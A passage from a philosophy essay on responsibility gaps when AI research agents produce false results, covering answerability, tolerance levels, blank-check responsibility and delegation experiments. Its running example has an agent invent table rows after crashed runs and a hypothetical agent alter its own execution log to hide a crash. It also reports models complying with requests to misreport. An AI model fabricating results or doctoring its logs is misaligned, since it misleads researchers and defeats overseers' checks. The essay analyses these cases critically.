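In a related legal objection, *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that the doctrine of superior responsibility assumes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a person is different in kind from controlling a weapon. A commander who fails to stop a soldier's crimes has failed to supervise someone who could have obeyed the law. This objection weakens the comparison with subordinates, but Köhler's argument does not need that comparison, since there are already standards for using dangerous tools.

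A more practical problem is that several people may be in charge. Nyholm would identify the most responsible human by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) objects that these may be different people. In the case of the fabricated table, the scientist could have stopped the agent and was well placed to inspect its log, but the agent builder decided what the software does after a crash, and the model developer understands the model best. This makes it hard to name one culprit, but it doesn't show that nobody is at fault.

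Calling someone a supervisor can also make them look more guilty than they are. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the drivers less able to avoid them. People could make the same mistake about a junior scientist whose lab gives her a week to approve 100 drafts. She is officially the agent's supervisor, but the person who set that schedule may deserve most of the blame.

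### If everyone took due care

Sometimes nobody is at fault. Köhler holds that if the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, as harm from any other instrument can be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this to a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. If she was not negligent, she is not to blame, and nobody thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility.

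They go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but there is no one to blame.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. So wherever blame is fitting it is possible to blame someone, and there are no responsibility gaps.

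The third step is doubtful. A patient saved by an anonymous blood donor seems to have a reason to thank the donor, even if nobody can find the donor. More importantly, the argument works only against the definition in the first step. Under Himmelreich's definition, a gap depends on whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible, not on whether blame is fitting, so a gap in that sense is not incoherent.

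Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a system that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and we do not expect to find someone to blame whenever a young child does harm. Himmelreich also admits that the definition seems too broad, because it counts the actions of animals. The reply is convincing but limited, because we would blame a lab that let a young child fill in a results table. The comparison therefore leads back to the question of whether it was reasonable to use the agent for this job.

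Some critics think that something is missing even when everyone was careful. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* sets out John Danaher's argument that people want to punish somebody when an agent causes harm. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no proper target, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap", and people may look for a scapegoat. The gap may be a serious social problem, but people's desire for a culprit does not show that there ought to be one.

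Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that responsibility gaps are undesirable by definition, much as a calamity is. If that is right, anyone who says that the two fabrications that get past a log inspection create a gap has to explain why it is bad that no one is to blame for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "deflationism", their name for the view that the gap is a false problem. Their distinction between forms of responsibility partly explains their concern, since a harm that calls for no blame may still call for an explanation. The claim "no fault, no gap" is therefore most plausible when it is limited to blame.

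Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see some value in research into these cases, but think it should be about control gaps. A control gap exists when an agent has less control over its conduct than it should have, or less than it should be able to imitate, and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely. A research agent that would invent numbers after a crash has a control gap even if no run has crashed yet. The designers and others who enable such a machine have a duty to close the gap. They can improve its conduct, enable its operators to intervene effectively, add safety barriers or restrict where people may use it. Software that fills in results tables only from saved measurements would be a safety barrier.

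This is useful because it tells people what to fix before anyone gets hurt. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that any control gap in an artificial agent will arise because its enablers failed to fulfil this duty, and that in principle they are to blame for it. That does not follow, because an agent may pose an unacceptable risk that none of the available tests reveal, and then its developers have a good excuse.

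### How many errors are tolerable

Engineers do not expect a system to work perfectly every time. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the idea of a "tolerance level" to explain who is responsible when an engineered system malfunctions, and argue that the same structure applies to killer robots. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) summarises their view as holding that responsibility for a weapon's mistakes falls on different people in different contexts, such as the operator or a defence contractor.

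To apply this to research agents using the illustrative figures, suppose everyone agrees to tolerate two undetected fabrications per 100 papers, provided the lab inspects the logs.

- If a new version of the agent fabricates results in 20 papers and the logs reveal 16, four get through. The agent builder is then the natural person to blame, if the builder had promised no more than ten.
- If the agent performs as promised but the scientist only reads the text, seven get through and the fault is hers.
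- If everyone does what they agreed to do, two get through. Blame could then only fall on whoever set the tolerance, and only if two was too many.

Such a scheme needs someone with the authority to set the level. Regulators do this for aircraft parts, but it is unclear who could do it for invented results in scientific papers. The group that lost three months never agreed to accept two in 100, and may not have known that an agent wrote the paper. An average also doesn't reflect how much damage each error does, and two fabrications in drug trials are much worse than two in papers that nobody reads. Simpson and Müller themselves deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about killer robots. In research, too, responsibility may matter less than whether the people who bear the risk have good reason to accept it.

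### Gaps or accidents?

Fabrications that survive a reasonable check are the easiest of the remaining cases to classify. If the lab was right to use the agent and inspected every log, the two fabrications that get through are accidents, at least as far as blame is concerned. They resemble the side effects of a well-tested drug, where doctors can predict how many patients will be affected but not which ones. This verdict can change as checking gets easier. If a program could catch both fabrications in a few minutes, a lab that did not use it would be negligent.

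It is harder to find a person at fault when the failure is novel. Suppose an agent alters its own execution log so that a crashed run appears to have finished, and nobody has ever seen or predicted this behavior. The scientist inspects the log and finds five successful runs. She knew that agents' papers often contain false numbers, but inspecting the log was the right response to that risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. This case would also be a gap on Himmelreich's definition, because a student who had altered the log would be to blame.

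"Accident" still seems the better word, because there is nothing anyone should have done differently. But the excuse is narrow. It stops applying soon after somebody publishes the first case, and it does not cover people who knew they could not predict what their system would do in a dangerous setting. Köhler thinks using an armed robot while knowing this is simply reckless. A developer who released a research agent without testing how it handles failed runs could not excuse the result as novel either.

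Harms caused by many small lapses are the best remaining candidates for responsibility gaps. Suppose five people in a lab each skip a different five-minute check, and each check would have caught one fabrication. Skipping one check deserves a mild reproach, but together the five people let five false papers through. De Jong worries that blaming everyone a little may not add up to the right amount of blame. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap by measuring theories against strong intuitions, and this concern fits that definition.

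Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can answer that the size of a harm does not settle how much blame is fitting, so each of the five contributors may deserve only mild blame. They would also look for an enabler who let the small lapses accumulate. If the head of the lab knew that people often skipped checks and did nothing, most of the blame belongs to the head. If nobody had the job of overseeing the whole process, the lab itself may be at fault for not assigning it. But where the lapses are spread over a lab, two companies and a journal, there may be no such person or organisation. "Accident" would describe such a case poorly, because each contributor did something wrong. If the idea of a responsibility gap is worth keeping, it is mainly for cases like this one.

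In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A "control misalignment" exists when control is not where it should be. Himmelreich and Köhler had already suggested treating the whole problem as conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of the concepts we use.

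Both of Veluwenkamp's concepts apply to the five skipped checks. If the lab kept no record of who skipped which check, outsiders face an epistemic gap that better records would have prevented. Control was also misaligned, since each person could prevent one fabrication but nobody was in a position to reduce the total. The new concepts are more useful than the old one for redesigning the lab. They do not settle whether blame for the five papers should exceed five mild reproaches, a question on which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks disagree with defenders of the original concept.

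## If no one is at fault: answering without blame, or accepting the gap

If a research agent secretly alters its own log, there may be nobody to blame for the false rows in a paper, but another group can still lose three months because of them. Some philosophers think people must answer for such a harm even though they did nothing wrong. Others accept that nobody is to blame and ask how much that matters.

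### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams was interested in the driver's "agent-regret", a sorrow that includes the wish that his own actions had played no part in the death. Maximilian Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, uses the case to argue for "strict moral answerability", a kind of responsibility that does not require fault. An earlier article, Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), sets out two clauses. A person is answerable for a harm if:

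1. the person caused the harm or contributed to it; and
2. the person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver hit the child, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions. So he meets both clauses, even though he did everything the obligation required. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. He should acknowledge his part in the death, explain what precautions he took and show that he takes it seriously. The answer can be short, but he owes it even if the parents already know he was careful, because they may still want to hear it from him. An eyewitness could describe the accident just as well but would not be answering for it.

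Kiener credits the basic idea of strict answerability to Duff. Like strict liability, the legal rule behind Duff's example of the water polluters, it doesn't require fault. But strict liability can lead to a conviction or a bill for damages even when someone shows that they took care. Someone who is strictly answerable owes an explanation, and can avoid blame by showing that they took care.

### Do reasons outlast an accident?

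Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. Suppose a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today but cannot go. The parent now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or, if that is impossible, making it up to the children another way. This is true even if the parent was justified in not going.

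The lorry driver is a harder case because he did not neglect any obligation. Kiener replies that the outcome still fell short of what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve. The driver can no longer save the child, so he should do the next best thing, and answering the family's questions is at least part of that. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would disrespect the family and injure them further.

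This is the weakest step in the argument. If the obligation was to take care, the driver met it in full. The reason behind the obligation, that children should not die on the roads, is still unmet, but everyone shares that reason. The argument therefore has to explain why causing the death means that he in particular owes an answer, and Gardner's claim does not explain this. Decency might also explain why he should speak to the parents. We would think badly of a passer-by who refused to tell them what she saw, even though she is not responsible for the accident.

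Kiener offers the view as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver but does not claim to have proved it. The explanation has some force, because the parents want more from the driver than from the passer-by. They want to know whether he was careful and whether the death matters to him.

David Shoemaker disagrees, arguing that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. An outcome reflects a person's judgment if they still endorse their reason for acting despite the harm, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something. The driver had no reason to hit anyone and has nothing to change, so Shoemaker concludes that the driver is not answerable.

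The two views differ less when applied to research agents. After an agent alters its log, the scientist has an obvious reason to change how she works, for example by storing the log where the agent cannot edit it. That makes her answerable on a generous reading of Shoemaker's test, but not on a stricter one, because she would be responding to new information and not to a flaw in her earlier judgment.

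### Who would have to answer for the table

Kiener thinks that everyone who develops or uses AI shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with doing so, and that each person also has obligations specific to their role. The table below applies both kinds of obligation to the people and organisations behind the fabricated table.

| | Contribution to the loss | Obligation to guard against false results | Answerable? |
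|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that produced the rows | General, and stronger if it sells the model for research | Probably |
| Agent builder | Let the agent fill in cells after a crash | Specific: to plan for failed runs | Yes |
| Deploying lab | Put the agent to work | Specific: to set rules for its use | Yes |
| Supervising scientist | Submitted the draft | Specific: to check what she submits | Yes |
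| Co-authors | Did part of the work or approved the paper | Depends on what they agreed to check | Some of them |
| Reviewers | Recommended the paper | Covers errors that a manuscript can reveal | Doubtful |

If the agent had altered its log, the last column would stay the same. The second clause covers a *kind of harm*, here other researchers relying on a false result, whether or not anyone could have foreseen how the harm would come about. Strict answerability therefore avoids the dispute about how specific a person's foresight has to be.

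The other group may also have to answer to its funder, whose money it spent on an untested method. If the funder asks why, "we relied on a peer-reviewed paper" is a good answer. Kiener similarly notes in passing that the child's parents might be answerable for their own conduct.

None of these people could have caused the loss alone. Kiener illustrates this with a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds up because it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash without the other.

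Philosophers disagree about how responsible Carol and Dan are, compared with two people whose actions would each have been enough. Carol and Dan each did less if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference, because the crash would not have happened without both of them. Kiener can leave this dispute open because a person either is answerable or is not, and even a tiny contribution is enough to make someone answerable. The size of the contribution may affect how strong the obligation to answer is and whom we should ask first.

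People who would have caused the harm, but did not, have nothing to answer for. If the journal had rejected the paper, a second journal might well have published it. On Kiener's view, the second journal is only a backup and owes the other group no explanation. But its existence does not excuse the first journal. Thompson reached the same conclusion about officials who say that someone else would have done what they did.

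### Too many people to ask

If Kiener is right, AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. The problem is then that nobody has time to demand an answer from everyone who helped build, sell and use a system, but picking out a few seems arbitrary and unfair. Kiener thinks one solution is for a suitable person to step forward and accept responsibility.

For a single paper, the problem does not look very serious. The other group can start with the scientist, which is hardly arbitrary because she submitted the paper and has the log. Kiener's own view allows this. The scientist can pass on any questions she cannot answer, such as why the software let invented numbers into the table. The reviewers are harder to reach because they are anonymous, but the editor could answer for the journal.

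The problem grows with the number of papers. Suppose a thousand labs each publish 100 papers written by the same agent, and two in every hundred contain a fabrication that survived a careful check. Two thousand groups might then want an answer from the agent builder. The builder could not write to each in detail, but it could publish one account of what went wrong.

A more basic objection is that Kiener has changed the subject. Matthias worried that nobody would be to blame, and nobody is to blame for the altered log even if six people have to answer for it. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is missing and we need it. Once we have a fair way of making people answer, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. Defenders of the gap therefore have to explain what blame adds.

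Answering is also easier than giving a full explanation, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry opaque systems will make impossible. Even if the scientist can never explain why the agent invented numbers, she can still say why she used it, what she checked and what she will do differently.

Daniel Tigard (2021) also denies that there is a gap, but for a different reason. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is still no gap. Kiener would disagree with the second claim, because people may have to answer even where blame would be mistaken.

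Tigard adds, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility may apply to some machines. This is more plausible than it sounds, because "responsibility" covers several things. We can criticise a research agent's output, correct the agent and ask it to explain itself without thinking that it deserves to suffer. But Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it actually reached a result, and that the agent faces no consequences if the explanation is wrong. An agent can therefore explain a result without being answerable for it in Kiener's sense.

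### Developers as parents

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about developers without relying on a prior obligation. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check for burns and help clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy and may not be to blame. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

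Goetze calls the parents' position "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The child acted independently, but the parents' past choices helped shape the child's behaviour. Developers have a similar relationship to their systems because they choose the training data, set the system's goals and judge when training is complete. Their profession also puts them in a good position to anticipate and correct harm. Goetze concludes that, even if they are not to blame, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and fix the system. In return, they may take some credit when a system does good.

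Goetze's idea of entanglement fits the agent builder best in the case of the fabricated table. The builder designed software to produce finished papers, and the invented rows reflect that aim even though nobody at the company wanted them. But Goetze also applies entanglement to the soldiers and politicians who authorised the use of autonomous weapons, so it would presumably cover the scientist and her lab.

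Goetze prefers this account to strict liability. A law can make a developer pay, but it doesn't settle whether the victims should blame the developer or what else the developer owes them. But Goetze also holds that an entanglement is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, and that weak entanglements give us a reason to act but not a duty. A programmer who loves her work would then owe the other group more than a colleague who wrote the same code but thinks of it as just a job, which seems wrong. Kiener's clauses avoid this result because both programmers contributed and both had the same obligation.

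### What a gap in blame would cost

The other response is to accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that this would do much harm. The harms critics of AI usually mention are weaker incentives, uncompensated victims, and anger with no proper target.

Some worry that people who cannot justly be blamed will lose the incentive to take care. Königs replies with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict what it would do, but she is obviously to blame. Gaps, if they occur at all, occur only where nobody was careless or malicious, so they cannot give anyone permission to be careless. It remains fair to blame, charge or punish people who are.

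This reply answers the claim that gaps excuse carelessness, but a smaller problem remains. Blame gives people a reason to meet the current standard of care but not to exceed it. If the standard is to inspect the log, no one is to blame for fabrications that an inspection misses, so fear of blame will not lead anyone to build a better check. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his conclusions to apply to it. They may not apply to the lab where five people each skip a short check. All five were careless, but each deserves only mild blame, which may not be enough to change what they do.

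Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Königs doubts that only people to blame can fairly be asked to pay, and insurers already pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. *Tragic Choices* suggests social insurance funds for harms that no individual should have to pay for.

A fund could also encourage labs to check their papers more carefully. In the earlier illustration of 100 papers, seven fabrications get through if the lab only reads the text and two if it inspects the logs. Suppose one in ten of these wastes 500 hours of another group's work. The expected loss is then 350 hours with reading alone and 100 hours with inspection. If the fund charges labs for the losses it expects them to cause, inspecting the logs reduces this lab's charge by the equivalent of 250 hours and takes 100 hours, at one hour per log. The lab would also save money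 by finding a better check than the standard one. The fund need not blame anyone, but it needs to know how each lab checks its papers, and the other group has to discover that the result was false.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it, is much harder to close than a gap in legal liability. One reason, which Königs mentions, is that Danaher does not consider negligence enough to deserve retribution. A careless company can pay damages, but that will not satisfy people who want someone to suffer for what happened.

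Danaher fears that people will then lose trust in the law. Königs thinks that penalties for careless or malicious people may satisfy part of the demand for punishment, and that we should not cater to the rest. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, agrees that we should resist the urge to punish for its own sake. Neither reply shows that people will. In a research lab, the most likely target is the person whose name is on the paper. *Tragic Choices* borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human user who takes the blame for a system they had no say in designing. A scientist who inspected the log and found nothing wrong could easily end up in that position.

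Königs had already conceded most of Champagne's point that responsibility gaps are undesirable by definition. If we define a gap as a *problematic* absence of responsibility, Königs would say there are no gaps. They then disagree mainly about the word "gap", and the actual drawbacks are the same under either definition.

### An experiment on delegation and cheating

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that offer some evidence on incentives. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the numbers themselves. The other groups had to have a simple computer program do it, and each group instructed the program in a different way.

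| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each number | About 75% |
| Chose the example data that trained the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for this group were nearly the same.

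Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable cheating feels. Turning a dial towards profit can get someone the same result as writing "if the die shows 1, report 6", without having to spell out the lie. This does not fully explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, which requires them to be just as explicit as lying in person. The team had not expected that drop. Delegating may have made cheating easier even when the instructions were explicit.

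The team then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, for a human and for a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, while about half of the human assistants refused, although refusing could cost them money. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, however, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for humans.

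These experiments test the incentive claim only indirectly. No condition changed how likely participants were to face blame or a penalty, so the results cannot show what happens when blame disappears. There was also no responsibility gap, because anyone who turned the dial to maximum profit wanted false reports and, as Königs would say, was to blame for them. Many people did it anyway. The risk may therefore come more from instructions that let people avoid admitting what they are asking for, even to themselves, than from cases where nobody is to blame.

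A scientist who asks an agent for "a strong paper" has given it an instruction rather like the dial. She may not want invented numbers, but she has not said what the agent should do if a run crashes. A more explicit instruction might help. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tested was an outright ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of each participant's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well, except with GPT-4. All four models are now old, and the stakes were a few cents, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current research agents. An explicit rule is also not enough by itself, since the agents in *Into the Unknown* were given written integrity rules and most of their papers broke at least one.

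### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher later went further than Königs, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are good. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person has two obligations and has to fail in one of them. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients. Whatever the doctor does, something morally important is lost, and others may blame the doctor for this unavoidable loss.

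People may cope with such choices by convincing themselves that nothing was lost, by choosing and living with the distress, or by handing the decision to someone else, who then bears the distress. A machine does not suffer from making the choice. Danaher therefore thinks delegating to one can spare everyone this distress, but only if we do not insist on tracing responsibility back to a human afterwards.

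One objection is that someone still chose to delegate. If a hospital's managers let a program divide the budget, they seem no less responsible than if they had divided it themselves. Danaher accepts that they are responsible for choosing to delegate. But that decision can be entirely justified, and Danaher thinks people often should not be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place. Another objection is that companies will call ordinary decisions tragic to escape criticism. Danaher answers that institutions should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

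Inventing numbers for a crashed run is not a tragic choice, because the agent could have left the cells blank without failing in any other obligation. The sepsis task from *Aligning AI Teams* comes closer, because no software could meet both of its goals. Even there, Danaher's argument would not justify leaving the choice to a team of agents. Danaher supports delegation only to systems we have good reason to consider reliable, and those teams often built software that missed many cases. The argument applies better to decisions such as how to divide research money between two diseases than to whether to report a failed run.

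### What blame does in science

Whether we can accept a gap in blame depends partly on what blame is for. Gogoshin reviews the main proposals, which are that blame may deter people, teach them to notice moral reasons, express a protest, or lead a wrongdoer to apologise and repair the damage. Gogoshin argues that the real aims here are responsible behaviour and less harm, and that we can pursue both without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer.

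Blame is hardest to replace as a deterrent, at least for people who are careless or dishonest. A scientist who knows that submitting unchecked tables could damage her reputation has a reason to check them. Blaming the agent would not have this effect because, as Mo observes, agents have no careers or reputations to lose. When no one is at fault, there is nothing to deter, but the people involved need a reason to improve their methods. Insurance charges or a duty to explain themselves could provide one.

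The journal can correct the record without deciding who should have noticed that the runs crashed. As soon as it knows about the crashes, it can remove the two false rows and warn readers. Other labs can search their own papers for the same error if they know which agent produced it and how. Blame might slow these corrections, because a scientist who expects to be blamed has a reason to keep quiet about a false row that only she has found. A rule that separated corrections from inquiries into fault would reduce that temptation, but would not remove it if an inquiry might still follow.

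Trust is more complicated because readers have to trust both results and people. Better records can support trust in results. Mo proposes that research tools should automatically save what an agent did and which data support each conclusion. Software could then check every paper for basic consistency, while people examined a random sample, any results the software flagged, and all high-stakes claims. Mo compares this with mathematics, where it does not matter how a neural network arrived at a conjecture once mathematicians have proved it. Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof, so trust in their results has to depend more on the records.

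Records alone do not show that anyone cares about the people who relied on a false result. Kiener suggests in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* that losing answerability would mean losing a moral conversation, which could be a serious loss even where losing blame would not. If the scientist explains what she checked and how she will prevent a repeat, the other group has some reason to trust her next paper.

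But the people the scientist answers to have to be able to believe her. Mo notes that we can rely on a colleague's answers partly because a colleague who gives unreliable ones loses credibility, and may be excluded from the field for misconduct. If the scientist could lie about having read the log without any risk of blame, they would have much less reason to believe her explanation. People can answer for a harm without being to blame for it, but this works only if they can be blamed for answering dishonestly.

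## Making someone responsible in advance by giving them a role

A lab could name one person to answer for its agent's papers before the agent has written any, and write that duty into the person's contract. If the agent then invented results in a way nobody could have foreseen, the group that relied on them would at least know whom to turn to. Philosophers first discussed this kind of proposal for autonomous weapons, and they disagree about how much responsibility a person can take on simply by agreeing to it.

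### The blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept most of Sparrow's argument about killer robots, including that someone must be responsible for every act in a war. But they think Sparrow overlooked a way to achieve this. A person of high military or political rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, even without any other connection to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person accepts it without knowing what the weapons will do.

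The proposal relies on the idea that people can create a connection by agreeing that it exists. Champagne and Tonkens argue that an agreement can connect an officer to a robot's acts, just as convention alone connects the word "chair" to chairs. They admit that scapegoating also holds someone responsible without a causal link, but they argue that the officer, unlike a scapegoat, consents. She knows the risks, signs willingly and gets the prestige of high office in return. If someone forces her to sign, she is not responsible, and the person who forced her arguably is.

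Armed forces already have a similar practice. A ship's captain accepts blame for misconduct by the officers under her, even when nobody can trace the misconduct to anything she did, because accepting that blame is part of her job.

Champagne and Tonkens argue that before a state deploys autonomous weapons, someone must sign to accept responsibility for them, though they do not recommend using such weapons. An officer who could face punishment has a strong reason to test the weapons and to refuse if the results leave her in doubt. If nobody will sign, the weapons should not be deployed. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop the development of these weapons.

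A research lab could adopt the same rule by requiring its director to sign for every paper an agent writes. This would be easy to administer, but it is less clear that signing could make the director deserve blame.

### Can anyone agree to be blamed?

Kiener argued in 2022 that accepting responsibility in advance cannot make someone blameworthy. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians, and its commander had signed a statement accepting responsibility for it. If she was not at fault, perhaps because she took a justified risk that turned out badly, blaming her is unfitting despite her signature. If she was at fault, perhaps because she skipped the tests, she deserves blame whether or not she signed.

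Kiener thinks this holds on each of the main theories of blame. Some philosophers regard blame as a negative moral judgement about a person, some as an emotion such as resentment, and some as a change in a relationship, such as no longer considering someone a friend. On all three views, blame responds to something the person did wrong. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell blame from sadness or disappointment. People cannot make it fitting for others to hate them by announcing that they deserve it, and Kiener thinks the same is true of blame. The same objection applies to punishment, because punishment expresses blame.

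Kiener argues that strict liability offences, which do not require fault, are a poor model for holding the commander responsible for a war crime. These offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, while a war crime is grave and carries a severe stigma. Strict liability also normally puts the costs of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it, and the commander is not the main person who benefits from the weapon.

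Champagne and Tonkens could answer that the commander chose this liability. But she chose only once, when she accepted her post, and she could not foresee what she would become liable for. She has no more control than anyone who enters a line of work with strict liability rules. Letting her decide case by case would give her more control, but then she might refuse, leaving nobody responsible. Kiener concludes that the commander needs a lot of discretion for the arrangement to be fair, but that it can close the responsibility gap only if she has very little.

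These objections are weaker when the person only agrees to pay compensation, because signing an agreement can make someone owe money for something that isn't their fault. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) mention parents who vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parents may owe the bank money, but nobody thinks they have done anything wrong.

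Champagne and Tonkens also extend the blank check to all autonomous robots and reply to Kiener. Under their rule, nobody may switch on a robot until someone has vouched for it, so the harm would not have happened without the vouching. They think this indirect fault is enough for blame when there is no other fault. They add that anyone who activates an autonomous robot knows it might do harm, even if they cannot know what harm.

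This reply still faces Kiener's first dilemma. The careful lorry driver shows that someone can contribute to a harm without being at fault for it. If switching on the robot was reckless, the person who did so is to blame for that, whether or not she signed anything. If she tested the robot properly and had good reason to use it, her signature helped make the harm possible but did not make it her fault.

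An appointment can still affect who is at fault, because it can change people's duties. In the case of the fabricated table, it was apparently nobody's job to compare the draft with the log. If someone had agreed to do this for every paper and then had not done it, she would be to blame for neglecting a task that others relied on her to do. Her agreement would matter because it created that duty. But this works only if the appointment gives her something definite to do, and agreeing to be "responsible for the agent" is too vague.

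### Agreeing to answer

Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, before or after it happens, by saying that they take responsibility for it. Answerability does not require fault, so the proposal avoids the first dilemma.

Kiener supports this idea with a comparison to promises. The philosopher David Owens argues that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help a friend move house, your friend can insist on it or let you off. Kiener thinks that people harmed by AI have a similar interest in being *owed* an explanation, beyond receiving one, and in deciding whether to release the other person from that duty. If nobody owes them an explanation, this interest can be met only if someone volunteers to take on the duty.

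One objection is that volunteering is unnecessary, because the injured people's needs may be strong enough to create a duty to help them. Kiener replies that needs usually create only a general duty to help, which the injured people cannot claim from anyone in particular. Needs also cannot create a duty to apologise, because an apology from someone with no responsibility for the harm is just an expression of regret. Even when someone already has a duty, taking responsibility can make it more definite, as a promise can.

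Kiener limits the power to people who were involved in developing or using the system. The closer they were to the harm and the more important their contribution, the more valuable their answer is likely to be. This limit addresses one criticism from Champagne and Tonkens, who regard people who take responsibility afterwards as martyrs. They say that a moral community should turn such people away, as it would a Hollywood celebrity who asked to be jailed for the genocide in Darfur. Unlike the celebrity, a scientist who offers only to explain her own agent's false results was involved in what happened and is not asking to be punished.

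Their other, stronger criticism is that nobody may volunteer after a disaster, and that by then it is too late to prevent the harm. Kiener accepts that voluntary answerability may only narrow the gap, and suggests requiring people to accept answerability in advance as a condition of certain jobs. This is fairer than a blank check because the person accepts a duty to explain, not the risk of a conviction.

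The value of the appointment depends on who is already answerable. If strict moral answerability is correct, several people already owe an explanation for the fabricated table, and the appointment mainly gives the other group one named person who has agreed to collect the explanations.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. Appointing someone to a role helps most directly with the gap in active responsibility, because it gives that person the job of preventing harm. It helps less with moral accountability, because the person may have a duty to explain what the agent did but be unable to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against "legal solutionism", which includes changing liability rules without saying how people's moral and social practices should change. A lab could make the same mistake by giving someone a title and changing nothing else.

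### A guarantor for AI-assisted research

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) suggest in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that a research team might appoint an "AI guarantor" or an expert in AI validation, so that one contributor takes responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work and others can hold that person accountable. Researchers differ in how well they can use agents and check the results, so it makes sense to give the job to someone who is good at it. The proposal is brief and doesn't specify what the guarantor would have to check or could forbid.

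The idea has a precedent in clinical studies, where, as Champagne and Tonkens point out, principal investigators already vouch for their research assistants' work. But a research agent, unlike an assistant, has no career to lose, so whoever vouches for an agent has to check more of its work.

In a warning that applies to their own proposal, Hosseini and colleagues also compare researchers who rely too much on agents to people who have crashed a Tesla while using its driving assistance. They think people in the loop would not be fully responsible for errors if they had too little training, did not know the agent's limits or could not check its results, for example because the results were too complicated for any human to understand. Since the machine cannot be accountable either, nobody would bear full responsibility. Appointing one of these people as guarantor would not close the gap, because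 it would not give them the ability they lacked.

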